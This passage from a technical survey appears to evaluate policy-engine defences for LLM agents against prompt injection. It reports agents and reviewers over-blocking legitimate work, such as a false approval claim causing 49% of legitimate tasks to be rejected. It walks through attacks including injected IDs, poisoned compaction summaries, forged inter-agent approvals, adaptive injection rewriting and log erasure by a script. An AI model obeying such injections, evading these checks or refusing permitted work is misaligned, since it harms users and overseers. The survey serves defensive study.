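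None of the three teams ran FIDES, but Costa and colleagues' classification of tasks gives a rough idea of what its design could achieve. Their percentages imply that a planner could complete 77 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, or about 79%, without seeing any of the data. A measured score could differ, because a real planner makes mistakes and FIDES can also let its planner look at some data.

CaMeL's results varied widely with the model and the benchmark. It completed 24.9% of tasks in Xu and colleagues' experiment, which mostly used small models, but 67.1% under attack with the much larger Qwen3-235B. It completed no AgentDyn tasks in either the MetaPermit or the ROPE tests. CaMeL needs its planning model to write a working program, and with one of the small models 68% of runs ended without one. A strong model can write the program, but the program still can't follow instructions that the agent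 finds only after it is written.

Progent fails differently because its model writes a policy, which the engine then enforces. In Xu and colleagues' tests, these policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models, even though they blocked between 25% and 77% of the writing calls the agents attempted under attack. In the two model families compared by size, larger models followed injections more often, and their policies did not offset this. With Progent, attack success rose from 3.0% on the smallest Qwen3 model to 14.2% on the largest.

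An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it does very little. DRIFT, another defence in the same experiment, plans the agent's calls in advance and uses a model to judge departures from the plan. With four of its 15 models, no attacks succeeded, but it completed fewer than 10% of the tasks under attack. CapLite completes more than that, but fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. In 43% of its failures without an attack, its planner had left out a writing call that the task needed. CapLite used 17,100 tokens per run, compared with 28,000 for the undefended agent and 93,700 for CaMeL.

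MetaPermit has the best results in its own comparison. On AgentDojo, it completed more tasks under attack than the undefended agent, which injections often diverted from its work. On AgentDyn, however, with the same model, MetaPermit completed about 14% of tasks under attack, compared with 58% for the undefended agent.

MetaPermit's decisions also vary between runs, even though its rules are fixed. Ma and colleagues gave it 50 authorisation queries, 20 times each, using the model MiniMax-M2.7. It reached the same verdict in all 20 runs for only 42% of the queries, compared with 32% when the model chose directly between "allow" and "deny". The verdicts varied because the model often assigned different attributes to the same call. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1.5% of attacks succeeded, so the zero in the table applies only to the model used there.

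On AgentDyn, ROPE let the agent complete more tasks than any other defence with low attack success. On GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks with ROPE, 18.3% with DRIFT, 15.0% with PFI and 6.7% with Progent. This result depends heavily on Claude Opus 4.8, which chose the rule for each argument and is a far stronger model than the agent. With cheaper models in that role, between 1.6% and 5.8% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed at most 23.3% of tasks. When Ma and colleagues prevented the cheaper models from loosening the default rules, no attacks succeeded, but task completion fell to between 15.0% and 18.3%.

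### Actions taken without approval

An agent that asks for permission at every step gets the same benign utility score as one that works alone, provided both finish the task. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this overlooks the main advantage of a policy engine, which is that the agent needs to ask for approval less often.

They therefore measure autonomy, the share of consequential actions that an agent carries out without human approval while still obeying the security policy. If Alice's request needs ten such actions and the engine asks her to approve two, the agent's autonomy is 80%. An agent that asks for approval before every consequential action scores zero, however many tasks it completes.

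Kolluri and colleagues compared PRUDENTIA, their agent that takes the policy into account when planning, with earlier agents on AgentDojo and on WASP, a benchmark of injection attacks against web agents. PRUDENTIA acted more autonomously than the earlier agents and completed at least as many tasks. It uses the same kind of labels as FIDES, so the gain comes from better planning and better questions to the user, not from looser rules.

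How an experiment handles approval requests can also change the utility score. Xu and colleagues answered none of CapLite's requests for confirmation and counted those tasks as failures, which made up 8% to 12% of CapLite's total failures. If a user had answered every request and all those tasks had then succeeded, benign utility would have been roughly 6 to 9 percentage points higher than 28.1%, but the higher score would have overstated the agent's autonomy.

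### Open privilege in five defences

An ordinary attack benchmark tests a policy only on the calls that the model proposes. If the model ignores the injection, the policy engine never decides on the attacker's call, so a policy that would have allowed the call gets the same score as one that would have blocked it. This becomes a bigger problem as models improve. In the MetaPermit tests, only 2.85% of attacks succeeded against MiniMax-M2.7 with no defence, which left little for any defence to stop.

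*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by presenting calls to the defence directly. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The correct solution is to read the file, list the scheduled payments and change payment 7 to 1,200. *Ajar* replays these steps and tests at each point whether the defence would allow other calls, such as checking the account balance, reading an unrelated file or redirecting the user's Spotify payment to the attacker. It built 10,471 tests like these from the 97 AgentDojo tasks, and 9,039 of them concerned calls that the task did not need.

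Unneeded calls differ in how much harm they can do, so each call *c* has a weight *w*(*c*). The weight is 1 for a reversible action such as reading the user's own data, 3 for a reversible action that affects someone else, 9 for an irreversible action that affects only the user, and 27 for an irreversible action that involves money or other people. If *N* is the set of unneeded calls and *A* is the subset that the defence allows, then

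leakage = Σ_{*c* ∈ *A*} *w*(*c*) / Σ_{*c* ∈ *N*} *w*(*c*).

Suppose a test contains only a balance check, with weight 1, and a payment to a stranger, with weight 27. A defence that allows the balance check and blocks the payment has a leakage of 1/28, or about 0.04. One that does the opposite has a leakage of 27/28, or about 0.96.

A defence could achieve zero leakage by blocking everything, so Ajar also measures *sufficiency*, the share of necessary calls that the defence allows. The table gives the results with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the policy, writing the program or judging the calls.

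| Defence | Leakage | Sufficiency | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 0.081 | 0.961 | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.090 | 0.700 | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 0.103 | 0.902 | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 0.111 | 0.715 | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 0.301 | Not measured | 92.4% | 89.0% |

Permission Assistant uses a model to judge each call, as does Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent. AC4A writes one set of permissions at the start of a task, while Progent can update its policy as results arrive. Auto mode's leakage figure covers fewer calls, because its agent did not issue every call the test required.

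AC4A's task completion rate is 37 percentage points lower than Progent's, but it does not leave noticeably less privilege open. Their leakage scores differ by less than 0.009. This difference does not show that Progent is tighter, because the uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap almost completely, and three runs of AC4A on identical input gave leakage scores from 0.096 to 0.136.

Progent reduced benign utility by almost 16 points in Xu and colleagues' tests, but here, with a stronger model writing the policies, it lost no tasks. Updating the policy also helped. When Sharma and colleagues froze Progent's initial policy, leakage rose from 0.103 to 0.161 and sufficiency hardly changed.

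For comparison, a list of the tools each task needs, with no limits on their arguments, has a leakage of 0.355. Claude Code's Auto mode is not far below this. A list that also restricts the tools to the correct arguments has a leakage of 0.002 and a sufficiency of 0.91. Nobody could write this second list in practice, because it uses the benchmark's own solutions, but it shows that the tasks need little open privilege.

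The rent task shows how the defences err. Sharma and colleagues tested each one with the correct new amount and three wrong ones. Progent and AC4A allowed all four. CaMeL denied all four, presumably because any amount would have to come from the landlord's untrusted notice. Permission Assistant allowed only the correct amount, but it evaluated the call from the user's request alone, without seeing the notice. It probably rejected the wrong amounts because they were implausible as rent, and might have accepted a false but plausible one.

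Leakage measures protection against injection only indirectly. Under the whole-context rule, an agent that has read nothing untrusted may make any payment, and Ajar would count all those payments as open privilege even though no injection could have caused them. Ajar's count of *admitted attacks* is a more direct measure. It is the number of AgentDojo attacks that would succeed if the agent obeyed them, because the defence allows every call the attack needs. Of 609 attacks, CaMeL, the only one of the five that tracks where data came from, admitted the fewest, with 16. Permission Assistant admitted 25, Progent 34 and AC4A 46.

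Ajar's results also depend on how it labels the calls a task needs. AgentDojo's checks confirm 27% of these labels, and the rest come from Ajar's own rules. A harmless calendar lookup counts as excess if the benchmark's solution does not include it, although its low weight limits the effect.

### A model that always obeys the attacker

A policy engine should protect the user even if the model follows every injected instruction. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) tested this worst case by replacing the model with a program that always obeys the attacker and tries every attack in a library, including different ways of writing the arguments. The test has 13 tasks and 12 simulated tools, including some for sending email, changing configurations and adjusting industrial equipment.

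Each unauthorised action has a severity from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or above counts as severe. The harm score is the severity of the worst action in each run, averaged across runs.

| Defence | Runs with a successful attack | Runs with a severe action | Mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| Spotlighting and a model that detects attacks | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| List of allowed tools | 92% | 62% | 7.08 |
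| Simple checks on arguments | 92% | 62% | 7.08 |
| Stricter checks on arguments | 62% | 8% | 2.92 |
| Permissions limited to the task | 23% | 0% | 0.69 |
| The same, with human review after untrusted reads | 9% | 0% | 0.26 |
| Human review without a policy engine | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |

Task-limited permissions cover only the actions and targets that the request authorises, and they restrict what the agent can send after reading confidential data. The attacks that still succeed put harmful content into permitted actions. For example, the agent may write a false reading in a report the user requested, or include a phishing link in an email to an approved recipient. Human review reduces these attacks because the engine refers even minor actions to a person once the agent has read untrusted data.

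With human review but no policy engine, every run included a severe action. The simulated reviewer caught 90% of bad requests at first but became less careful as requests accumulated, and the attacker could keep trying until one got through. When Aljumaily and colleagues allowed only one approval request per run and denied the rest automatically, the share of runs with a severe action fell to 17%. The reviewer's behaviour was an assumption, so this is weak evidence about how often real people would make such mistakes.

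Permissions limited to the task did well partly because the policy uses the same list of authorised actions that the researchers use to score the attacks. A real policy writer doesn't have that list. In a further simulation, mean harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62 when each policy rule had only an 80% chance of being present, and to 3.21 when the chance was 60%.

Aljumaily and colleagues also ran the 13 tasks with two real but small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. With the engine in place and permissions limited to the task, the models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of attack runs, but the attack succeeded in only 1.3% and 7.7%. Every successful attack produced the same false report. On the larger model, spotlighting combined with a detector did better than the engine and stopped all the attacks. But these attacks were fixed texts, and Nasr and colleagues found that defences of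 this kind can fail once the attacker adapts.

### Fixed attacks and deterministic rules

Tests with fixed attacks can provide stronger evidence about a deterministic rule than about a trained model. If the rule uses only labels and arguments, it gives the same verdict on every wording of an injection that leads to the same call, so one test can cover them all. The ROPE paper checked this with AutoDojo, a program that repeatedly rewrites an injection to defeat the defence it faces. On Qwen3-235B, AutoDojo raised attack success from 7.1% to 28.5% against DRIFT, which uses a model to judge departures from the plan. It made almost no difference to attack success against ROPE.

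This advantage does not extend to the arguments, as Aljumaily and colleagues found when they tested two sets of argument checks. The two seemed equally good against fixed attacks on the larger real model, where 21% of attacks got past the simple checks and 22% got past the stricter ones. The team then listed 33 attacks that wrote the arguments in different ways, such as adding a second recipient or disguising a file path. The simple checks would have allowed 18 of these and the stricter ones 6. A simulated attacker who could vary the arguments over 25 attempts succeeded in 85% of cases against the simple checks and 31% against the stricter ones.

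A large number of runs can also make a benchmark's coverage look broader than it is. AgentDojo v1.2.2 has 949 pairs of user tasks and attacks, but only 35 attacker goals. Xu and colleagues left out one goal that needed no tool call and ran the remaining pairs on 15 models. No attack succeeded against CapLite in the resulting 13,935 runs. This is good evidence that CapLite handles the other 34 goals, but it doesn't show how often it would fail against attacks that use a different tool, an unlabelled source or an argument that CapLite doesn't protect, such as the date of a payment.

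## Case studies of policies that fail or block legitimate work

Benchmarks measure how often a defence fails, but individual cases are better for finding the cause. They can also show what legitimate work a stricter policy would block. In several of the cases below, a policy strict enough to stop the attack would also block what the user asked for.

### A relative's ID in a message

Ji and colleagues tested existing defences in a simulated smart home where an agent controls the front door. Guests can leave messages, but only the owner can grant access to the house. The owner asks the agent to give access to a daughter and says her ID is in the recent message. With CaMeL in place, the planning model correctly planned to read the message and then grant access to the ID in it. But an attacker had added a different ID to the message, and the agent let the attacker in.

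Ji and colleagues present this as a way around CaMeL, but they don't say whether they had switched on a policy for the ID. They describe CaMeL's two models and fixed plan, but not the tags that record where each value came from. A policy that required a trusted ID would have stopped the call or referred it to the owner, as with the account number on Alice's electricity bill. The result therefore shows what happens without such a policy, and is weak evidence of how CaMeL behaves with one. It is still a useful warning, because somebody has to write that policy for every sensitive argument.

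SEAgent would not solve the owner's problem either. Ji and colleagues don't report running it on this request, but their labels suggest what it would do. They assign the labels EXECUTE and HIGH to a smart-lock tool that grants guest access. Their policy on injected tool results denies calls to tools with those labels after the agent has read from a source labelled EXTERNAL and UNFILTERED. A tool that reads guests' messages is UNFILTERED by their criteria, so the policy would deny the smart-lock call if that tool is also EXTERNAL, which depends on where it operates.

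| Object label of the message tool | Access for the daughter | Access for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| EXTERNAL | Denied | Denied |
| LOCAL or PHYSICAL | Allowed | Allowed |

The label could realistically be PHYSICAL, since Ji and colleagues give that label to the tool that reads a smart lock's access history. No label would let the daughter in and keep the attacker out.

A deployer could change the policy from "deny" to "ask". But the prompt that Ji and colleagues describe shows the information's path and a short description of the risk, and both IDs arrive by the same path. To tell them apart, the owner would need to see the ID itself and know the daughter's real one. SEAgent records the arguments of each call, so its prompt could include the ID.

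A program that reads the message more carefully can't reliably solve the problem. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, prove a limit for any system that sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote it. Let *p*_L be the probability that the system accepts the ID when the genuine sender wrote the message, and *p*_A the probability when an attacker wrote it. Then

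*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A),

where *P*_L and *P*_A are the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If an attacker imitates genuine messages well enough to bring this distance down to 0.1, a system that accepts 95% of genuine IDs must accept at least 85% of forged ones. An injected command is easier to detect because genuine messages rarely contain one, but a plain line with an ID in it is exactly what the owner expects.

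The remaining option is to authenticate the source of the ID. The system could accept an ID only from the daughter's verified account, or the owner could register the daughter's ID. Either method would distinguish the two IDs, but someone has to set it up before the owner makes the request.

In the same house, IsolateGPT failed for a reason that is easier to fix. It normally flags calls that aren't in the central model's plan. But it starts an extra model for the intermediate steps of a longer plan, and Ji and colleagues found that nothing properly checked that model's permissions. Text from a poisoned database reached the extra model and made it open the door. In their larger test, 3% to 6% of attacks through the extra model succeeded, compared with 43% to 55% when the poisoned text went to the central model. Checking the extra model's calls would stop the attacks that go through it without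 refusing anything the owner wants.

### Wikipedia as a trusted source

SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks in API-Bank. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues had labelled the Wikipedia tool UNFILTERED, so the policy on injected tool results denied the second step. They suggest a real deployment could avoid this by labelling the tool TRUSTED.

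Relabelling Wikipedia would be a mistake, because almost anyone can edit it. It would also contradict the instructions that Ji and colleagues gave their labelling model, which class all information published directly from public channels as UNFILTERED. The new label would fix two blocked tasks by opening a route from Wikipedia to every tool, including payments and door locks. SEAgent's engine checks more specific policies first, so a deployer could instead allow only the path from the Wikipedia tool to the appointment tool and leave the general policy in place. An edited article could still affect what the agent writes in a health record, so for that tool it would be safer to ask the user.

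Other labels in the paper are probably too strict. Ji and colleagues label the tool that searches a user's saved payees EXTERNAL and UNFILTERED, so SEAgent would deny any payment after the agent had looked up the payee. The list of saved payees could have made Alice's payment safe. Ji and colleagues also give different integrity labels to two tools that both report a user's investments, so an agent could place an order after calling one but not the other.

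People and the labelling model mostly agreed on the 80 tools in InjecAgent. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.92 for integrity and 0.77 for sensitivity. They disagreed, for example, about a tool that opens web addresses. People rated it MODERATE because it could lead to a phishing site, but the model rated it LOW, and all three SEAgent policies on untrusted sources exempt LOW tools. People and the model could also make the same mistakes, which κ would count as agreement.

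Even a reliable source can carry an attacker's text. A bank's transaction list is accurate about dates and amounts, but whoever sends a payment usually writes its description. In one attack that Fei and colleagues studied, a user asked about spending in March, and one transaction contained an instruction to pay the attacker. They recommend deciding trust separately for each field, so that text written by someone else isn't trusted just because a trusted tool returned it. FIDES can assign trust by field, but SEAgent cannot.

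### Summaries stored as user messages

A correct label can get lost later in a session. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session nears that limit, the program running the agent has a model summarise the earlier turns and continues from the summary, a process called *compaction*. The summary may combine the user's requests with text from documents and attackers. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and each time the program inserted the summary as a user message.

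Mistaking a summary of the session for the user's request is dangerous for a defence like Progent, which derives its policy from that request. Fei and colleagues had Progent write a new policy for each request because the agent completed the second task in 41 of 60 sessions that way, compared with only 7 when the policy was fixed at the start of the session. In the March spending example, Progent first blocked the payment to the attacker, since the user had only asked a question. A model then compacted the session and listed the blocked transfer in its summary as unfinished work. Progent treated the summary as the user's request and wrote a policy that allowed one transfer, to the attacker's account.

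A controlled comparison shows that the summary's position was the cause. When the summary was in the user's position, the new policy named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases. When the same summary arrived as a tool result, the policy did not change in 28 cases.

The small model GPT-4o-mini wrote those summaries. Stronger models marked the injected commands as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address. The policies then rarely included that account or address. But the stronger models seldom marked false information that contained no command. In one test, the user first gave the landlord's account number and asked about a notice, where the attacker had written a different account number as ordinary information. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent.

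| Text used to write the policy | Model that wrote the policy | Policies that allowed payment to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | GPT-4o | 91% |
| Summary | GPT-5.5 | 59% |
| The user's own messages | Either | 0% |

When Fei and colleagues let an agent act under policies written from the summaries, it paid the wrong account in 33 of 80 runs.

Of 410 banking policies written from summaries that left out the attacker's account, 78 still allowed the attacker's transfer, often because they didn't restrict the payee at all.

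In Fei and colleagues' solution, the program attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message on arrival. At compaction, it keeps an exact copy of every tagged message alongside the summary. Before Progent writes a new policy, a gate checks that the tags are valid and that the messages are in order, with none missing. The policy writer then sees only the user's messages, while the agent can still read the summary. If a check fails, the policy permits nothing.

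In 40 sessions under attack, seven attacks succeeded when the policy came from the summary, and none succeeded when the gate was in place and the agent read the summary. With the gate, the agent completed 19 tasks when the summary arrived as a tool result, compared with 27 when there was no compaction. Fei and colleagues ran these tests on replayed benchmark sessions and have not yet built the gate into a product. The gate also can't help when the user lets a document supply a value, as the owner did with the daughter's ID.

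The study mainly concerns policies derived from requests, but origin labels could fail in the same way. An engine that labels every user message as trusted would also label the summary as trusted. CaMeL completed the attacker's action in 3 of 36 banking runs after compaction, presumably because its planning model treated the summary as the user's request. An engine could instead label the whole summary as untrusted, as the rule in FIDES implies. That would be safe, but under the whole-context rule the agent could not take any privileged action for the rest of the session.

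### SEAgent's memory module

SEAgent's memory module stores each user request, tool result and database passage with a number and a record of its source. When a new request arrives, a language model selects the numbers of the relevant entries. Ordinary code then copies those entries word for word into the agent's context, rather than summarising them, and links them to their sources again. An instruction injected through a text message is therefore still linked to the text-message tool when the agent rereads it in a later round.

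Ji and colleagues prove that a restored entry gives an attacker no route beyond those the original text already offered. They report no attack aimed at the module, and their proof barely covers entries that the model leaves out. The model reads the stored history, including any injected text, so an attacker might get it to omit Alice's earlier instruction not to pay a disputed bill. Fei and colleagues' gate checks for missing user messages for this reason.

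Omissions can also happen without an attack. In API-Bank tasks with two tools, SEAgent with the memory module got 50% of calls right, compared with 74% for an agent that kept the whole conversation. It did slightly better than that agent on tasks with one tool and on tasks with three or more.

The module also does not track text through files. Suppose an agent uses a tool with LOW sensitivity to copy text from a web page into a note, then reads the note in a later round with a tool labelled LOCAL. The graph then shows only the local tool as the source, and the policy on injected tool results no longer applies.

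### Forged approvals between agents

When several agents work together, one agent may act because another has approved the action. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when that approval is false. In the system tested, one agent retrieves documents, a second reviews the proposed action and a third carries it out on a database of emails. The test has 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe.

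Safin and colleagues first replaced the reviewer with a program that forged approvals. Without further checks, every unsafe action went ahead. When the system required both a signed approval and an independent policy check, none did. They then tested the two requirements separately against an attacker who had the signing key. The signature alone stopped no unsafe actions, because the attacker could sign the forged approvals, while the policy check alone stopped them all. In that test, the policy copied the safe and unsafe labels that the team used to score the results, so the result shows only that the system enforced its policy. They also repeated the attack with both requirements and a handwritten policy that listed the permitted actions and the data each could affect. Again, no unsafe action went ahead.

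In a second attack, a retrieved document falsely claimed that the task already had approval. The reviewing model approved none of the unsafe tasks, but the false claim also led it to reject 49% of the legitimate ones. The policy check couldn't correct these rejections because it can only block actions that the reviewer has approved. Safin and colleagues added another model to remove false claims of approval before the reviewer saw them, which reduced wrongful rejections to 7%. The reviewer then approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, and the policy check blocked those.

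This is a good argument for keeping the policy engine separate from the models, although the evidence comes from one language model and a small set of tasks. A good policy was also unusually easy to write for these tasks, since the handwritten one gave the correct answer on all 60.

### Shell commands

A policy engine can usually determine what a payment tool will do from its name and arguments. A shell tool's effects are harder to predict because it runs whatever command the agent writes. SEAgent gives the whole tool one set of labels, so an agent that has read an untrusted web page can't even use the shell to list the files in a folder.

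The same labels also leave a gap in the policy on injected tool results. Ji and colleagues label the shell tool LOCAL, although a shell command can download a web page. The policy does not apply to a page fetched this way, just as it does not apply to Alice's local file.

In *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, Jing (2026) examines an engine that identifies which program each command runs and which files it affects, then allows the command, denies it or sends it for review. The engine does not consider what led the agent to issue the command. In a test of 65 scripts, 25 had effects forbidden by the policy with the engine off, and none did with it on. The engine also let all eight harmless scripts run. Jing wrote both the rules and most of the tests, so the engine may perform worse on other commands.

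Jing's account of the engine's limits is more useful than the score:

- **Complex commands.** The engine can't list the effects of some constructions in advance, such as a command that uses the output of another command as its argument. It marks these as undecidable.
- **Earlier commands.** One command can change where the system looks for programs, and the next can call a program by name. The engine judges them separately, so it can't know which program the second command will run.
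- **Effects outside the file system.** The engine reasons about files and folders. It has no model of what a network request does, so it can't judge whether a command is sending private data to an attacker.
- **Renamed programs.** The engine can identify a renamed program by its contents, but only if somebody maintains a list of known programs.

Jing also found errors that would be easy to repeat. An early version of the engine couldn't read commands with broken syntax, so it treated them as empty and found nothing to deny. The corrected version refuses such commands. Later, Jing relaxed a rule that had sent every command without an identifiable file to review. The engine then allowed a command to delete a folder and its contents, because a stray space had prevented the engine from identifying the folder. An engine has to distinguish commands that affect no files from commands whose files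 it couldn't identify.

Moving a policy to another operating system can introduce errors. Jing translated 216 commands from an earlier Windows benchmark to Linux, and the engine allowed 30 that the Windows policy would have blocked. Twenty were allowed because of faults in the translation, and the other ten because the Windows policy protected files by name while the Linux policy protects them by location.

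Giving an agent narrow tools is safer than giving it a shell. Jing's engine also accepts requests that state the operation and files directly, so it doesn't have to interpret shell syntax. If an agent needs a shell, the deployer can run it in an isolated environment without network access, which contains the effects of any command the engine wrongly allows.

### Legitimate influence from outside

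Some actions need information that isn't in the user's request, and the user knows this. If a user asks an agent to send money to a friend, the agent may have to look up the friend's account number. The number influences the payment, but the user still chose who gets the money.

In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested whether defences that measure influence can recognise this. One such method removes each part of the model's input in turn and records how much less likely the proposed call becomes. It then compares the support from the user's request with the support from untrusted text. A lower score means the untrusted text had relatively more influence, which makes the call more suspicious.

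The team built 24 cases in two versions, with the same authorised action, such as a payment, in both. In one version the user supplied a required value, such as the account number, and in the other a legitimate tool returned it. The team also tested calls the user had not authorised, such as a payment to a different person.

With both scoring models, all 24 authorised actions scored as more suspicious when the value came from the tool than when it came from the user. Unauthorised actions scored as more suspicious still on average, so the score contains information about attacks. But moving the value from the user to the tool changed the score more than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one did. A threshold that flagged none of the authorised actions caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised actions with one scoring model and 18 of 48 with the other.

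AgentWatcher has a model reason about the text that influenced a call. When outside text agreed with the user's request, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the text conflicted with the request, it flagged every action of both kinds. An attacker could therefore block legitimate work by adding a conflicting instruction to the outside text.

AttriGuard reruns the agent with outside text given less control over it, to check whether the agent would still make the same call. A call that exactly matches one from the rerun passes automatically, and other calls can go to a further review. AttriGuard blocked 47% of authorised calls and 36% of unauthorised ones, though the uncertainty is too large to conclude that it blocks authorised calls at a higher rate. The review blocked a larger share of unauthorised calls than of authorised ones, but more than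 half of all unauthorised calls had already passed automatically.

The effect of a block also depends on what the agent does next. In full runs with conflicting outside text, the attacker's chosen effect occurred 3% of the time with AttriGuard, down from 24% without it. AttriGuard blocked 13 of the attacker's proposed calls, and in 12 of those cases the agent went on to do what the user wanted. It also blocked nine legitimate calls, and the agent recovered from none of those blocks. A separate bug in the tested version meant that a block could switch off the usual check for the next group of calls, so 18 of 168 privileged calls ran without that check.

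Ahad and colleagues did not test origin labels, but the whole-context rule has a similar, more extreme problem. It would block the payment to the friend whenever the account number came from an untrusted source. Policies can avoid this by naming the lookups allowed to supply a value, as those in Agenra do.

### Harm through permitted actions

A policy can fail because it already allows the harmful action. In Fei and colleagues' tests with the gate, five or six of the 40 policies still allowed a payment to the attacker, depending on how the agent received the summary. The user's request had not restricted the payee, so a policy that followed the request faithfully did not either.

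Jing repeated the script test using AppArmor, a Linux security system, instead of the engine to enforce the same policy. AppArmor failed to prevent 8 of the 25 forbidden effects, partly because it couldn't stop a script from destroying files in a folder where the script was allowed to write. In runs without the engine, one script erased 47 entries from the experiment's log, which was in such a folder. Deployers who need a reliable record of an agent's actions should keep it where the agent can't write.

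The gate also fails if Alice copies a false account number from the agent's reply into her next request. It treats everything in the user's message as the user's own words, including pasted text, so it would authenticate the attacker's number. The program could reduce this risk by showing the source of any account number in a reply, though Alice would still have to notice the source.

### Approval requests and tired users

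The solution to many of these problems is to ask the user. This works only if the user reads the requests, and a badly designed engine can produce far too many. In Jing's test with 65 scripts, the engine returned "ask" 532 times, never for a real action. It was reacting to comments and to standard lines that the test software had added around the commands. The real actions produced 77 "allow" and 54 "deny" verdicts. A user answering every request would have made about eight decisions per script without preventing any harm.

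The surplus requests were easy to remove. When the engine stopped scripts for "ask" as well as "deny", it blocked all eight harmless scripts. After Jing removed comments and standard lines from the scripts before the check, the same strict setting blocked none of the eight and still stopped every forbidden effect. Jing counted requests but did not study how people respond to them, so the test does not show how quickly users would stop reading them carefully.

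Even an attentive user will make mistakes if an attacker can keep trying. Aljumaily and colleagues' simulated reviewer started with a 90% catch rate. If each decision is independent, a reviewer with that rate has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of approving at least one of ten harmful requests, and the chance would be higher for a tired person.

Another response is to have a model review the calls instead, as Codex does with Guardian, which judges whether the user authorised each call that has side effects. Fei and colleagues inserted an attacker's payment into Codex sessions after compaction. Guardian approved 2 of 33 such payments where the user had told the agent to follow a landlord's notice, and none of 18 where the user had not. They then rewrote the stored summary to include a false statement that the user had a payment pending to the attacker's account. An older version of Guardian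 approved 5 of 33 payments, while a newer version, which treats the summary as the assistant's words, approved none.

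## Deployed systems and reported incidents

GitHub has built an origin-based policy into GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product that runs AI agents for routine project work such as sorting bug reports, updating documentation and reviewing changes. A developer describes the job in ordinary English, and an agent running Claude, Copilot, Codex or Gemini does it on GitHub's machines, usually with nobody watching. According to MCP Directory's *GitLost*, GitHub began previewing the product in February 2026, and it was still a technical preview in July.

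These agents can process a lot of text written by strangers. A project keeps its code and discussions in a *repository*. If the repository is public, almost anyone can open an *issue* to report a bug or ask a question, or a *pull request* to propose a change to the code. Microsoft (2026) reports injection attempts in public repositories that use AI-assisted workflows from several vendors. These attempts are not evidence of how well any policy stops such attacks.

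GitHub's *Under the hood* assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. To limit the harm, GitHub mainly uses *integrity filtering*, which controls what GitHub content the agent can read, and *safe outputs*, which control what changes it can make.

### Integrity levels

According to its documentation, GitHub assigns every issue, comment, pull request and code change one of five levels. The level depends on the author's relationship to the repository, whether the maintainers have merged the item, and whether the repository is private.

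| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and changes in the main version, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Content by the repository's owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from within a public repository rather than from an outside copy; everything in a private repository; content by certain bots |
| Unapproved | Content by contributors and first-time contributors |
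| None | Content by everyone else |
| Blocked | Content by users on a block list |

A maintainer can change the level of particular items. GitHub's software starts from the level in the table and applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the author is on the block list, the item is blocked.
2. If the item has a label that the maintainers use for refusals, its level drops to none.
3. If the author is on a list of trusted users, the level rises to at least approved.
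4. If the item has a label that the maintainers use for approvals, the level rises to at least approved.

GitHub records which account posted each item, so an attacker can't raise an issue's integrity level by rewording it. However, GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* warns that an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can post comments that still count as approved.

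An account can also post text that its owner didn't write. Dependabot, one of the trusted bots, proposes updates to a project's external packages and normally copies the packages' release notes into its pull requests, so text by a package's author can reach an agent as approved content. So can a customer's email that an employee pastes into a private repository.

### Filtering what the agent reads

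The developer sets a minimum integrity level, `min-integrity`, in the file that describes the workflow. The agent reads GitHub through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. A program called the MCP gateway sits between the agent and that server.

Suppose the minimum level is "approved" and the agent asks for the open issues. The gateway fetches them, and a component called a guard works out the level of each issue. A second component, the reference monitor, compares the levels with the minimum and removes every issue below it. The model receives the shorter list, and the gateway logs each removal with the name of the issue's author and the reason.

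The reference monitor only compares sets of tags, while the guard handles everything specific to GitHub, such as what counts as a collaborator or a merged change. GitHub Next's engineers chose this division so that they could add other sources, such as Slack or the issue tracker Jira, by writing a new guard for each.

This is close to the strict version of Biba's model, which forbids a program from reading anything below its own integrity level. If the same filter protected Alice's inbox, it would hide the stranger's email, and her agent could still make payments. The filter would also hide the electricity company's bill unless she had listed the company as trusted.

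Filtering can provide noninterference, too. Let *I*(*z*) be the level of item *z* and *m* the minimum. The agent sees only the items for which

*I*(*z*) ≥ *m*.

If *y* is all the items below *m*, changing *y* doesn't change the model's input, so *P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*, *y*′). Posting a comment doesn't let a stranger add an action or, in principle, stop one.

Long lists are probably an exception. Tools often return them one page at a time, and the gateway removes items from each page after fetching it. If a page holds 30 issues and strangers have just opened 30 new ones, the agent could receive an empty page and act as if there were nothing to do.

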